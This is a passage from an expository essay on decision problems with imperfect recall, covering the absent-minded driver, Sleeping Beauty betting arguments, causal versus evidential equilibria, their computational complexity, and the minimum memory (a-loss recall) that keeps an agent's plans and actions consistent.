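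Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to make sense of. Perhaps the driver reasons that he would have changed his plan at an earlier intersection if he had wanted to, so wanting to change it now means that this is the first. But by the same reasoning, a driver who confirms his plan may well have confirmed it at the previous intersection too, so he seems to have no reason to rule out being at the second.

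The rule is also hard to apply, since the driver can't recognise a first visit. If a passenger asked him only at the first intersection whether he wanted to keep to his plan, he would learn from the question where he was.

Halpern also argues that information sets don't capture what an agent knows about its own policy, and he proposes a richer model that can represent this knowledge explicitly. His point creates a difficulty for the driver who wants to switch to 1/3. If he switches at the first intersection and remembers doing so, he can tell at the second that he has already passed one, because he is no longer following the plan he made in the bar, and he should exit for certain. If he forgets that he switched, he arrives at the second intersection still planning on 2/3, although his calculation assumed that the switch would apply there too. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, who can overwrite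 his program, avoids both problems only if he no longer knows which program he started with.

### Choosing the policy and leaving it alone

Perhaps the driver should simply carry out the best plan, whether he remembers it or works it out again at each intersection. Wei Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a forum post that shares its title with the paper by Aumann and colleagues, asks why they didn't tell him to do this. Dai lists several drawbacks of action-optimality. It is more complicated than planning-optimality and requires a probability of being at the first intersection. Several policies can be action-optimal when only one is best. For the driver without a coin, no policy is action-optimal, although he clearly does best to continue.

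The alternative in the post is updateless decision theory, which other users of the forum had helped to develop. An agent that follows it chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff as seen from the start, and keeps to that standard wherever it later finds itself. Dai represents the driver as a procedure that takes a random input and returns "exit" or "continue". The trip is a program that runs the procedure once and gives a payoff of 0 if it returns "exit". Otherwise the program runs the procedure again with a new random input, and the payoff is 4 for "exit" and 1 for "continue". The average payoff is highest if the procedure returns "exit" for a third of its inputs.

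On this view, the driver controls the answer his decision procedure gives, and the same procedure runs at both intersections. He can therefore settle both acts without influencing a distant intersection. The second observation of Aumann and colleagues, that the same reasoning applies at both places, is then a reason to drop their first, that he controls only his act at the current intersection.

A driver without a coin has good reason to pass up an exit he values at 2 and settle for 1, even though this seems to ignore his own beliefs. His valuation is correct. If a sneeze made him swerve into an exit, and it was equally likely to happen at either intersection, he would average 2. But he can't get this by deliberating, because any argument for exiting would already have persuaded him at the first intersection.

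Dai admits in the comments that the theory doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection and is therefore not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. Another commenter doesn't see this as a gap, because the probability depends on the driver's decision, so he can work it out only after deciding.

Policy choice also faces a practical objection, because a forgetful agent who relies on it needs to remember at least the policy. When two plans tie, as they can in the garage with the sign, the agent can't recover which one it chose by working the plan out again.

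Dai guesses that the economists were asking what is rational for human beings, who might find this way of deciding too alien to adopt, and weren't thinking of an AI that could modify itself to use any decision theory. But some work in their own field comes close to this approach. Piccione and Rubinstein lean toward committing to the best plan, and Halpern and Pass's main solution for games assumes that players commit to a policy before the game starts. Dai adds an explanation of why a driver who never made a commitment should still act as if he had.

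### Drivers in the laboratory

People face problems like the driver's. Levati, Uhl and Zultan mention in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (2014) that two of their mothers take daily pills for blood pressure and often can't remember whether they have taken today's. To study such decisions, experimenters need participants who forget what they have just done.

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that standard methods can't produce the driver's absent-mindedness, and tested Gilboa's game instead. They paired participants who received identical payoffs. One decided at the first exit and the other at the second, but neither knew which role he had or whether his partner had already acted. When participants met a new random partner each time, their behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both behave alike, which matches the best plan the driver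 can make in the bar. When the same two people played together repeatedly, they learned to coordinate, with one exiting and the other continuing.

The results with changing partners support Gilboa's prediction, and so indirectly Aumann, Hart and Perry's. The results with fixed partners support Piccione and Rubinstein's complaint, since these pairs settled on a solution that no single driver could use. Nobody in the experiment had forgotten anything. Deck and Sarangi add that a participant who exits also risks his partner's money, and that people seem to like leaving others a decision to make. Both could make participants less willing to exit than a lone driver would be.

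Deck and Sarangi tried to make students at the University of Arkansas forget their earlier choices. They approached the students in busy places such as the student union and gave them handheld computers. In each five-second period, a student had to choose "stay" or "exit" on a small road map and also match a letter for 10 cents. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, and the student's first choice applied to the first exit and the second to the second exit. After a memory test, the students completed a planning phase in which a single choice applied to both exits, as if they were programming a futuristic car. Deck and Sarangi conclude that the students were absent-minded but otherwise behaved rationally, and that a substantial number acted as the paradox predicts.

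Levati and colleagues found a flaw in the comparison between the planning and decision phases. In the planning phase, a student could only choose to stay at both exits or leave at both. In the decision phase, the student could choose differently each time, and so could randomise in a way the planning phase did not allow. The results could therefore differ even if nobody had changed their mind.

The experimenters corrected this by letting participants choose probabilities in both stages. Each participant filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each intersection and then put it back. In the planning stage, participants filled one urn for each of 56 maps, made from 14 sets of payoffs in four background colours. In the action stage, they filled an urn for each of 144 decisions, which included each of the 56 maps twice and some extra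 maps. Participants had no time limit, because the experimenters wanted deliberate choices.

A participant could still have guessed that maps late in the session were probably repeats. So in some sessions the computer randomly assigned the two urns to the intersections, and participants knew that each assignment had a one-half chance. In half the sessions the experimenters also asked participants to guess which intersection they were at and bet on their guess. Combining these two variations gave four versions of the action stage.

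If the driver can change only his present act, the best plan remains optimal in the action stage. If he treats his later act as something he can change too, he should exit more often than he planned to. Levati and colleagues found that participants did exit more often in the action stage, in all four versions and for ten different sets of payoffs. This favours Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation as a description of how people behave, though it doesn't show that anyone performed it. The planning stage always came first, so practice or boredom may explain part of the difference. Aumann and colleagues could accept the result without changing their view, because their claim is about what a rational driver would do, and people may be getting it wrong.

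## Beliefs about where one is, and the decision rules that go with them

A self-locating belief is the probability an agent gives to being at each of the points it can't tell apart. So far the driver has formed his by counting how often he would be at each intersection over many trips. Some philosophers and game theorists count differently, and this changes which bets he should accept and sometimes how he should drive.

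### Counting visits or counting runs

The usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga presented in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

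Thirders answer 1/3 because they count wakings. In 1,000 repetitions, heads leads to about 500 wakings and tails to about 1,000, so about a third of wakings follow heads. Halfers answer 1/2 because they count runs of the experiment. On their view, waking gives Beauty no information about the coin, because she was certain that she would wake at least once. Heads keeps its probability of 1/2, and the two tails wakings have probability 1/4 each.

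Piccione and Rubinstein defined thirding and halving for decision problems in general, calling them consistency and Z-consistency respectively. Under thirding, the probability of being at a point is the chance of reaching it in a run, divided by the expected number of visits to its information set. Under halving, the agent considers only the runs that reach the information set, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and divides each run's probability equally among its visits to the set.

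Suppose the driver continues with probability 1/2. Thirding, the rule he has used so far, gives probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. A halfer notes that half of the trips end at the first exit and contain one visit, while the other half contain a visit to each intersection. The halfer splits the probability of the longer trips equally between their two visits, and so gives probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 to being at the first. For a driver who continues with probability p, halving gives 1 − p/2 instead of 1/(1 + p). The two rules agree in problems without absent-mindedness.

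Piccione and Rubinstein found both rules reasonable. One of their arguments for thirding also considers what time it is. In Beauty's case, the coin and the day make four combinations, which one might take to be equally likely. Being awake rules out heads on Tuesday and leaves three, each with probability 1/3. A halfer can object to the initial probabilities, since Beauty knew what day it was before the experiment.

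Tewolde and colleagues call the general form of the halfers' rule "generalized double halving". If Beauty learns that it is Monday, the rule still assigns heads a probability of 1/2, because the researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands.

### A money pump

Piccione and Rubinstein also found a problem for halving, in an example with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. A halfer values the bet at 0.55 − 0.50 = $0.05 and accepts. But after tails she accepts it twice and loses $2, so she loses an average of 45 cents per run. A thirder values the bet at (1.10 − 2)/3 = −$0.30 and refuses it. This is the correct average per offer, since Beauty gets an average of 1.5 offers per run.

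The halfer still comes out ahead whenever the coin lands heads, but a further bet before the experiment can make her loss certain. Suppose this bet wins her $1.50 on tails and loses her $1.40 on heads. She believes the coin is fair, so she expects to gain 5 cents on average and accepts. Overall, she loses 30 cents on heads and 50 cents on tails. A set of bets that someone accepts one by one, but that together guarantee a loss, is called a Dutch book. The bookmaker needs no secret knowledge for this one, because the offer is the same at every waking.

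### Allowing for the second waking

The halfer went wrong by ignoring that she would accept the bet twice after tails. Whether she should take this into account depends on how she connects her present choice with her choice at the other waking.

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it causes. Accepting the bet now doesn't cause Beauty to accept it at the other waking, so she holds her other choice fixed, as Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver does. Under evidential decision theory, she judges an act by what she should expect given that she does it. She can't tell the wakings apart and will reason the same way at both, so if she accepts now, she should expect to accept both times after tails.

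An evidential halfer therefore values the bet at 0.55 − 1 = −$0.45 and refuses it. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) credits Arntzenius with noticing in 2002 that such a halfer calculates differently, and Draper and Pust with pointing out in 2008 that the usual Dutch book doesn't work against her.

An evidential thirder makes the opposite mistake to a causal halfer. Suppose a bet loses Beauty $3 on heads and wins her $1 at each of the two tails wakings. Accepting it loses her 50 cents per run on average. The evidential thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win $2 in total if the coin landed tails, so she values the bet at (−3 + 4)/3 = +$0.33 and accepts. The table shows how each kind of Beauty values the two bets at a waking.

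| How Beauty reasons | Wins $1.10 on heads, loses $1 at each tails waking | Loses $3 on heads, wins $1 at each tails waking |
|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Evidential halfer | −$0.45 | −$0.50 |
| Causal halfer | +$0.05 | −$1.00 |
| Evidential thirder | −$0.97 | +$0.33 |
| Actual average per run | −$0.45 | −$0.50 |

Beauty bets twice if the coin lands tails, so she has to give tails double weight. A causal thirder does this by treating tails as twice as probable as heads, and an evidential halfer does it by counting the payoffs of both bets. A causal halfer does neither, and an evidential thirder does both, which gives tails four times the weight of heads.

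In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Vincent Conitzer finds that a causal thirder always chooses the acts that maximise the expected payoff as seen from the start, provided that the payoffs from separate wakings add up. A causal halfer sometimes doesn't. He doesn't think this settles what Beauty should believe. A halfer could say that once Beauty is awake, she should care about her expected payoff given her present beliefs, not the payoff she expected beforehand. A halfer could also adopt evidential decision theory.

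Abramowitz's *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) objects to judging Beauty by the expected value of her bets. Under the Kelly rule, a gambler stakes the share of her wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Suppose Beauty can bet on tails at even odds at each waking. If she stakes a share f, her wealth is multiplied by 1 − f after heads and by (1 + f)² after tails. Growth is fastest at f = 1/3, which is also the Kelly stake for someone who thinks tails has probability 2/3. So a thirder stakes on waking what she would have planned to stake beforehand, while a causal halfer sees no advantage and stakes nothing. Abramowitz shows that thirders who size their bets optimally are safe from Dutch books and that halfers are not.

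*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halving by rejecting causal decision theory for this problem. On Tuesday, Beauty can treat her Monday choice as fixed because it is in the past, but on Monday her Tuesday choice is still to come. A causal theorist can reply that the drug will erase her memory of whatever she decides on Monday, so she has no more influence over Tuesday than over the past. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* raises a difficulty for evidential theorists by constructing a variant of the problem in which they accept a sure loss.

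### Four answers for the driver

The same four combinations give the driver three different probabilities of continuing. A causal thirder settles on 2/3, as Aumann, Hart and Perry showed.

An evidential halfer also settles on 2/3. When he considers a new probability p, he assumes that he uses it at both intersections. Every trip passes at least one intersection, so he gives each destination the same probability as he did in the bar. His expected payoff is still 4p − 3p², which has its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Schwarz concludes that there is no paradox for halfers.

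Piccione and Rubinstein, however, say that halving leaves the paradox in place. Their test of time consistency holds the driver's belief from the old plan fixed while he considers a new one. A halfer who planned to continue with probability 2/3 gives probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection, and under this test he wants to switch to 5/12. The disagreement is therefore about whether a driver who considers a new policy should also revise his belief about where he is. Under evidential decision theory he should, because if he would choose 5/12 now, he probably chose it at any earlier intersection too.

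Mismatched pairs of belief and decision rule do worse. A causal halfer who planned to continue with probability 2/3 values continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, so he wants to continue for certain. The only plan he would not want to change is to continue with probability about 0.74, which earns 1.316 per trip instead of 1.333. An evidential thirder chooses to continue with probability about 0.53, which earns 1.275.

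Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2022 that the two matched pairs are always compatible with the best plan, a result that Tewolde and colleagues restate. A causal thirder or an evidential halfer who can randomise and follows a planning-optimal policy never wants to change it at an information set. The driver problem shows that this guarantee does not extend to the mismatched pairs.

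*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends this approach to Newcomb's problem, where nobody forgets anything. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box. A causal agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the opaque box.

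But if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent might be the simulation. A causal agent that assigns this probability 1/2 expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 by taking one box instead of two. Cooper and colleagues show that suitable self-locating beliefs can lead a causal agent to follow the best plan whenever the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. When the predictor's behaviour changes abruptly, in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind always work.

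### The case for 0.53

Milano and Perea also arrive at 0.53, though they don't rely on evidential decision theory. In their model, each of the driver's three destinations has its probability under p, split evenly between "early" and "late". The case that he rules out on seeing an exit therefore had probability (1 − p)/2. The remaining cases have a total probability of (1 + p)/2, so the driver's expected payoff is

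(4p − 3p²) / ((1 + p)/2).

This is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The answer is below 2/3 because the denominator grows with p. The driver would get 2/3 again if he updated by imaging, which moves the excluded probability to the most similar remaining case, in which it is early and he will end up in the disastrous area. Imaging gives the same beliefs as halving.

Milano and Perea reject it because it exposes the driver to a Dutch book spread over time, which they call a Dutch strategy. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3. His probability of ending up somewhere safe (home or the motel) is then also 2/3, and it stays 2/3 while he is on the road.

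- In the bar, he accepts a bet that wins $1.50 if he ends up safe and loses $2.50 otherwise. He values it at about 17 cents.
- At each intersection, he accepts a bet that loses $1 if he ends up safe and wins $2.10 otherwise. He values it at about 3 cents.

A safe trip passes two intersections, so he loses $2 on the road and 50 cents overall. If he ends up in the disastrous area, he loses 40 cents. Milano and Perea prove that he is protected against bets of this form only if his probability of ending up safe rises from p to 2p/(1 + p) when he is on the road. In this case the new probability is 4/5, which is also the thirder's answer.

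This argument supports thirding, but it doesn't support driving with p = 0.53. A causal thirder also has a probability of 4/5 and refuses the bets at the intersections, but continues with probability 2/3. Milano and Perea get their result by assuming that the driver values only the bet in front of him, because he has no immediate control over the other one. But when they work out how he should drive, they have him set one probability for both intersections. They also criticise Aumann, Hart and Perry's approach on the grounds that two stages of the same person would probably change their minds together.

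If the driver treats his bets as he treats his driving, halving is no longer vulnerable. He expects to accept at both intersections on a safe trip and lose $2, so the offer is worth −63 cents to him. Draper and Pust described the same escape for Beauty. If he instead treats his driving as he treats his bets, he returns to 2/3.

The 0.53 answer also hurts the driver without a bookmaker. On the road, a driver who planned on 2/3 values his trip at 1.60 and would value it at 1.67 if he switched to 0.53. He would therefore pay up to 0.07 to switch, although switching lowers his average payoff by 0.06 per trip.

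### Plans as places in a landscape

Tewolde and colleagues treat the expected payoff as a polynomial, and their approach also covers the evidential halfer. The polynomial gives the payoff of each policy, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. The probabilities at one information set form a block of variables.

- A planning-optimal policy is the highest point in the whole landscape, the global maximum.
- An evidential equilibrium is a policy that an evidential halfer would not change at any information set. It is a point from which the agent can't get higher by changing any one block while the others stay fixed.
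- A causal equilibrium is an action-optimal policy, which a causal thirder would not change. It is a KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), which means that the slope is not uphill in any direction the agent can move. The ground is either level or rises only towards places that are off limits, such as probabilities above 1.

Every planning-optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. An example from Tewolde and colleagues, retold here as a walk, shows that neither converse holds. A walker comes to a fork where he can go left, go right or sit down. Going left at the first fork leads to a second fork that looks the same. Going right at either fork leads to a door, where he no longer knows which fork he came from. Pulling the door is worth 1 if he came from the first fork, and pushing it is worth 5 if he came from the second. Every other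 outcome is worth 0.

His best plan is to go left or right with equal probability and then push, which is worth 5/4. Going right and pulling is worth only 1, but it is an evidential equilibrium because he would have to change what he does at both the forks and the door to do better. Sitting down, with a plan to push if he reaches the door, is worth 0 but is still a causal equilibrium. Changing his choice at one fork gains him nothing, because he needs to go left once and right once to win the 5. Sitting down isn't an evidential equilibrium, since switching to a coin toss at both forks would be worth 5/4.

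Similarly, the driver whose home is at the end of the highway and who always takes the first exit is in a causal equilibrium but not an evidential one. When a problem has only one information set, as his does, the evidential equilibria are exactly the best plans. Without absent-mindedness, evidential and causal equilibria are the same. In that case, the woman who parks on the less convenient lower level because she expects to look there can still be in equilibrium, and an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

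A single agent who can randomise always has equilibria of both kinds, because it has a best plan. With several players, evidential equilibria may not exist, but Lambert, Marple and Shoham showed in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018) that causal equilibria always exist in finite games.

### How hard it is to find them

With perfect recall, a computer can find an agent's best plan in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the tree. Forgetting makes this much harder. Any polynomial in the agent's choice probabilities is the payoff of some decision problem with imperfect recall, so a general method for finding best plans would also maximise any such polynomial. Tewolde and colleagues' 2024 paper compares the three kinds of solution for a single agent. In that comparison, high precision means that the allowed error can be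 exponentially small in the size of the tree.

| Task | High precision | Coarse precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some plan reaches a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an evidential equilibrium | PLS-complete | Polynomial time if each information set has few actions |
| Find a causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. PLS contains problems that one can solve by repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring option until no neighbour is better, though this may take a very long time. CLS, a part of PLS, contains similar problems on a smooth surface. Causal equilibria are easy to check because the agent only needs to compare single actions. To check an evidential equilibrium, the agent has to compare every way of randomising, and nobody knows a quick general test.

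*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests algorithms on 61 problems with up to millions of decision points. Some model an agent that can't tell a test in simulation from real use. Some resemble the game Battleship, except that the player forgets every shot that missed. Others are random trees.

Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, finished on only 17 of the 61 problems. The other algorithms looked for causal equilibria. Gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the steepest uphill direction, converged on 44 problems within the limits on time and steps. A version of regret matching converged on 55 and needed no tuning. This method keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the current mix of actions, and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. It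 reached the highest payoff that any of the algorithms found on 43 problems, against 27 for gradient descent. AMSGrad, a more elaborate gradient method, converged on 60 problems, but the experimenters gave it the best of 27 settings for each one.

In the results that Tewolde and colleagues report in detail, the faster methods found the best plan wherever Gurobi could confirm what it was. But those problems were small, and for most of the large ones nobody knows the best plan's value. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which both gradient descent and regret matching settle on a causal equilibrium whose value can be arbitrarily far below the best plan's.

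## How much memory makes plan and action agree

The driver's trouble starts because he doesn't know how far along the highway he is. But an agent that always knows what stage it has reached can also come to reject its best plan if it has forgotten something else. Piccione and Rubinstein show this in their Example 2, which Halpern and Pass call the match-nature game. A game with a card has the same structure.

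### A forgotten card

The card is red or blue with equal probability. The agent looks at it, then either stops for a payoff of 2 or goes on. If it goes on, it forgets what it saw and has to name a colour.

| Card | Stop | Go on and name red | Go on and name blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Blue | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The agent has one information set for seeing a red card, one for seeing a blue card, and one for naming a colour. No run passes through the same information set twice, so by Isbell's result the agent can't gain by randomizing. If it always stops, it earns 2. If it always goes on, it averages 0.5 by naming red and −1 by naming blue. If it goes on only after seeing a red card and then names red, it averages 2.5. The planning-optimal policy is to go on only after seeing a blue card and then name blue, which averages 3.

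Now suppose the card is red. Under the plan the agent stops and takes 2, but it would get 3 by going on and naming red. The plan therefore fails the test of time consistency, which lets the agent revise its present choice and all later ones. Every other plan fails as well, so this agent, unlike the driver, has no policy that it would never want to change. With either card, the agent wants to go on and name the card's colour, but no policy does this for both cards, because the agent can't tell them apart when it names a colour.

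Suppose it gives in and goes on with the red card, intending to name red. When it has to name a colour, nothing will show that it changed its mind, so it will infer from its plan that the card was blue, name blue and get −6. If it did this every time the card was red, it would average −1 instead of 3. It does better to keep to its plan, as in Battigalli's argument about the garage with the sign.

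The agent would get its 3 if it could remember the change of plan. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that someone who can wait to see the card before deciding can choose the colour better than someone who decides beforehand. They think a complete model should specify whether the agent can postpone decisions and how far it can use what it knows now to influence what it does later.

### One remembered bit

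Suppose the agent can carry one bit of memory to the last stage, enough to record which colour it saw. It then goes on with either card, names the right colour, and averages (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. It also has perfect recall, so its plan and its action no longer conflict. When it sees a red card, it wants to go on and name red, which is now also its plan.

The bit is worth 0.5 per run to this agent. Without it, the agent can be sure of the colour at the last stage only by never reaching that stage with a red card, which lowers its payoff by 1 whenever the card is red.

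In Halpern and Pass's (2014) *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, the agent chooses how much to remember. It picks a Turing machine (an idealised computer program) to act for it, and the machine's complexity reduces its payoff. At any moment the agent knows only its machine's current state, so its information sets depend on the machine it picks. In the card problem, a machine needs an extra state to distinguish red from blue at the last stage. The agent should include that state if the complexity penalty for it is less than 0.5 per run. If the penalty is larger, the agent does better to forget the card on purpose.

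They show that under natural assumptions about these costs, evaluating a machine in advance and evaluating it partway through lead to the same choice. Switching machines partway through is equivalent to running a combined machine that behaves like the old one until the switch and like the new one afterwards. Roughly, the agent could have chosen the combined machine at the start, so if the switch were worth making, the original choice would not have been the best one. An agent tempted by the red card has to take into account the cost of remembering what it decided.

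### The least memory that is always enough

Perfect recall makes plan and action agree, but Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a weaker condition is enough for the planning-optimal and time-consistent policies to coincide. The problem must be free of absent-mindedness. In addition, if the paths to two points that the agent can't tell apart separate at a chance move, the agent must have passed through the same information sets on both paths. This requirement doesn't apply when the paths separate at the agent's own choice. In Battigalli's interpretation, the agent always remembers what it knew about chance moves but may forget its own choices.

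The condition fails in the card problem because the deal separates the two paths to the last stage, and the agent sees a red card on one and a blue card on the other. The garage without the sign satisfies it, because only the woman's own choice of level separates the two paths to the lobby. Her plan of always using the less convenient lower level is action-optimal but not time-consistent, because the test for time consistency lets her revise both choices together.

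An agent can violate the condition even if he never knew what chance did. Suppose a visitor comes to an oak door and an iron door in random order. At each door he can stop or walk on. He sees which door he is at but can't remember whether he has already passed the other one. Stopping at the first door is worth 3, stopping at the second is worth 0, and walking past both is worth 2. His best plan is to stop at whichever door he reaches, since he then always stops at the first.

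But suppose he plans to walk past both. When he comes to the oak door, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so stopping there is worth 1.5 to him. Walking on is worth 2, so he keeps to his plan. The same holds at the iron door, so the plan is time-consistent even though it earns 2 when he could have 3. Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 6 has this structure. With the card, by contrast, the agent wants to abandon its best plan.

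Kline (2002), in *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency*, found that a-loss recall is exactly the memory an agent needs to be safe from both problems, whatever the payoffs. The condition comes from Kaneko and Kline (1995), in *Behavior Strategies, Mixed Strategies and Perfect Recall*. It concerns the agent's experience on the way to each point, written as a list of information sets and acts. An agent has a-loss recall if, for any two points it can't tell apart, the lists are either the same or first differ in the act it took at the same information set.

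- "Entrance, up, lobby" and "entrance, down, lobby" pass the test, because they first differ in what the woman did.
- "Red card, go on" and "blue card, go on" fail, because they already differ in what the agent saw.
- The driver fails too. His list at the first intersection is just the beginning of his list at the second, so the two never differ in an act. He would need some record of the intersections he has passed.

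Under a-loss recall, a policy is planning-optimal if and only if it is time-consistent. Kline also proved that for any tree without a-loss recall, this equivalence fails for some payoffs. So a-loss recall is the weakest condition on memory that guarantees the equivalence whatever the payoffs. Less memory is enough for some payoffs. For example, if stopping were worth 5 in the card problem, the agent would stop with either card and never want to do otherwise.

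A-loss recall permits more forgetting than Piccione and Rubinstein's condition. Suppose the upper level of the garage without the sign has a ticket machine, where the woman has to choose how many hours to pay for, and the lower level has none. By the evening she has forgotten both the machine and the level. Suppose also that a train happened to run late that morning and she never hears about it. The paths "late train, up, machine" and "punctual train, down" separate at a chance move, and only one of them passes the machine, so Piccione and Rubinstein's condition fails. But if she knew which level she had chosen, she would know whether she had passed the machine, so a-loss recall holds. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, explains that an agent with a-loss recall may forget things it has observed if it has also forgotten something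 it did.

### After a mistake

Time consistency constrains a policy only at information sets that the policy can reach. An agent that departs from the policy by mistake may reach other information sets, where a-loss recall doesn't guarantee that it will still want to follow its plan.

Suppose an agent chooses between a direct road and a detour. The direct road leads to a fork, where the agent can turn left or right. On the detour, it can stop for a payoff of 2 or go on to the same fork. At the fork, it no longer knows which way it came. Turning right is worth 4 after the direct road and 0 after the detour. Turning left is worth 0 after the direct road and 3 after the detour. The best plan is to take the direct road and turn right. If the agent takes the detour by mistake, it wants to go on and turn left, although it had planned to turn right at the fork. Its memory satisfies a-loss recall,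 since the two paths first differ in its own choice of road.

Kline (2005) gives a problem of this kind, in which no policy would satisfy the agent at every information set, including those it could reach only by mistake. A stricter condition, occurrence memory, solves this. An agent with occurrence memory remembers everything it has observed and can forget only what it did. At the fork, it would remember whether it had faced a choice on the detour. Kline's results imply that a single agent with occurrence memory always has a best policy that it would still accept after a mistake.

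### Why an agent can afford to forget its own acts

A policy gives an agent information as well as instructions. If the woman always parks on the upper level, she doesn't need to remember this morning to know where her car is. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) proves that when an agent with a-loss recall follows a policy without randomising, all the points where it could actually be within any one information set follow the same sequence of its own actions. The agent can therefore infer whatever it has forgotten from its policy. The paper also shows that the agent can carry out every non-randomised plan that it could have carried out with perfect recall. A single agent without absent-mindedness never needs to randomise, so perfect recall would not raise its best payoff.

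The agent's plan doesn't determine chance events, so it can't supply a forgotten observation in the same way. In the card problem, the agent can infer the colour from the plan at the last stage, but only because the agent gives up the chance of 3 with a red card. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) calls this kind of forgetting "signal loss".

Piccione and Rubinstein's proof of their result depends on the same difference. Suppose an agent has a planning-optimal policy but, on reaching an information set X, would like to change what it does from there on. If it could make the change and later remember having passed through X, it would follow the new plan from X onward and the old plan everywhere else. This patched plan would earn more on average than the original, because the change looked better at X and each run passes X at most once. By Isbell's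 result, some version of the patched plan without coin tosses does at least as well.

The patched plan doesn't need memory that the agent lacks. It would need such memory only if, at some later information set Y, it prescribed one act if the agent came through X and another if it didn't, and the agent could arrive at Y both ways. The two paths can't separate at a chance move, since the condition says that the agent then passes the same information sets on both, and only one of them goes through X. So they would have to separate at one of the agent's own choices. But an agent that doesn't randomise always chooses the same way there, so it can reach Y by only one of the two paths. Since the agent can follow the patched plan, the original plan can't have been the best one.

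In the card problem, the argument fails at this last step because the agent can reach the naming stage with either card, depending on chance, and the patched plan would require it to name a different colour for each.

The argument assumes that the agent knows its policy and carries it out, so forgetting its own acts is harmless only as long as it remembers that policy.

### Naming the colour first

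The order of the choices also matters. Suppose the agent names a colour before it sees the card and seals the answer in an envelope, then looks at the card and decides whether to stop or go on with the sealed answer. Each policy earns the same as before, because in the original problem the agent also had to name a colour without knowing the card. The best plan is still to name blue, stop with a red card and go on with a blue one, for an average of 3.

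But now the agent wants to stop at the red card, as it had planned, because the envelope contains "blue" and going on would yield −6. In the original order, it could imagine changing both its present choice and its later one, but here it has already made the other choice.

Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, use reordering as a general method. In one example, someone rolls a die, and then Alice and Bob each choose a side of their own coin. They win if the sides match after an even roll or differ after an odd one. Alice gets a hint about the roll, while Bob sees nothing. If we treat them as one agent and Alice chooses first, the agent forgets the hint before Bob's turn and doesn't have a-loss recall. If Bob chooses first, the agent forgets only Bob's choice, and a-loss recall holds. Since neither sees the other's choice, the order doesn't affect how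 often they win.

A computer can quickly check whether reordering works for a given problem and, if it does, find the best plan in polynomial time. Gimbert and colleagues also prove that any problem without absent-mindedness has an equivalent one with a-loss recall, although the equivalent problem may be exponentially larger and may involve more than reordering. By Kline's theorem, planning-optimal and time-consistent policies coincide in the rewritten problem. Rewriting helps find the best plan, but it helps an agent stick to that plan only if the agent can make its choices in the new order. An agent that has to name the colour last still faces the red card first. Unlike the remembered bit, the envelope leaves the average payoff at 3.

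### When the agent's tastes change

More memory doesn't help agents that abandon their plans because their preferences change, as in the time inconsistency that Robert Strotz analysed in 1956.

Suppose that on Sunday a man considers going for a run on Monday. The effort will reduce his wellbeing by 6 on Monday, and the run will raise it by 8 on Tuesday. He is biased towards the present, so anything in the future counts for half as much as it would today. On Sunday both the effort and the benefit lie ahead, so the run is worth −3 + 4 = 1 to him and he plans to go. On Monday he feels the effort in full while the benefit still counts for half, so the run is worth −6 + 4 = −2 and he stays at home.

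The reversal occurs because present bias changes the weight of the effort relative to the benefit when Monday comes. Discounting the future wouldn't cause it alone. If each day of delay reduced the value of everything by a tenth, the run would be worth 1.2 to him on Monday and 1.08 on Sunday, so he would plan to run and then do it.

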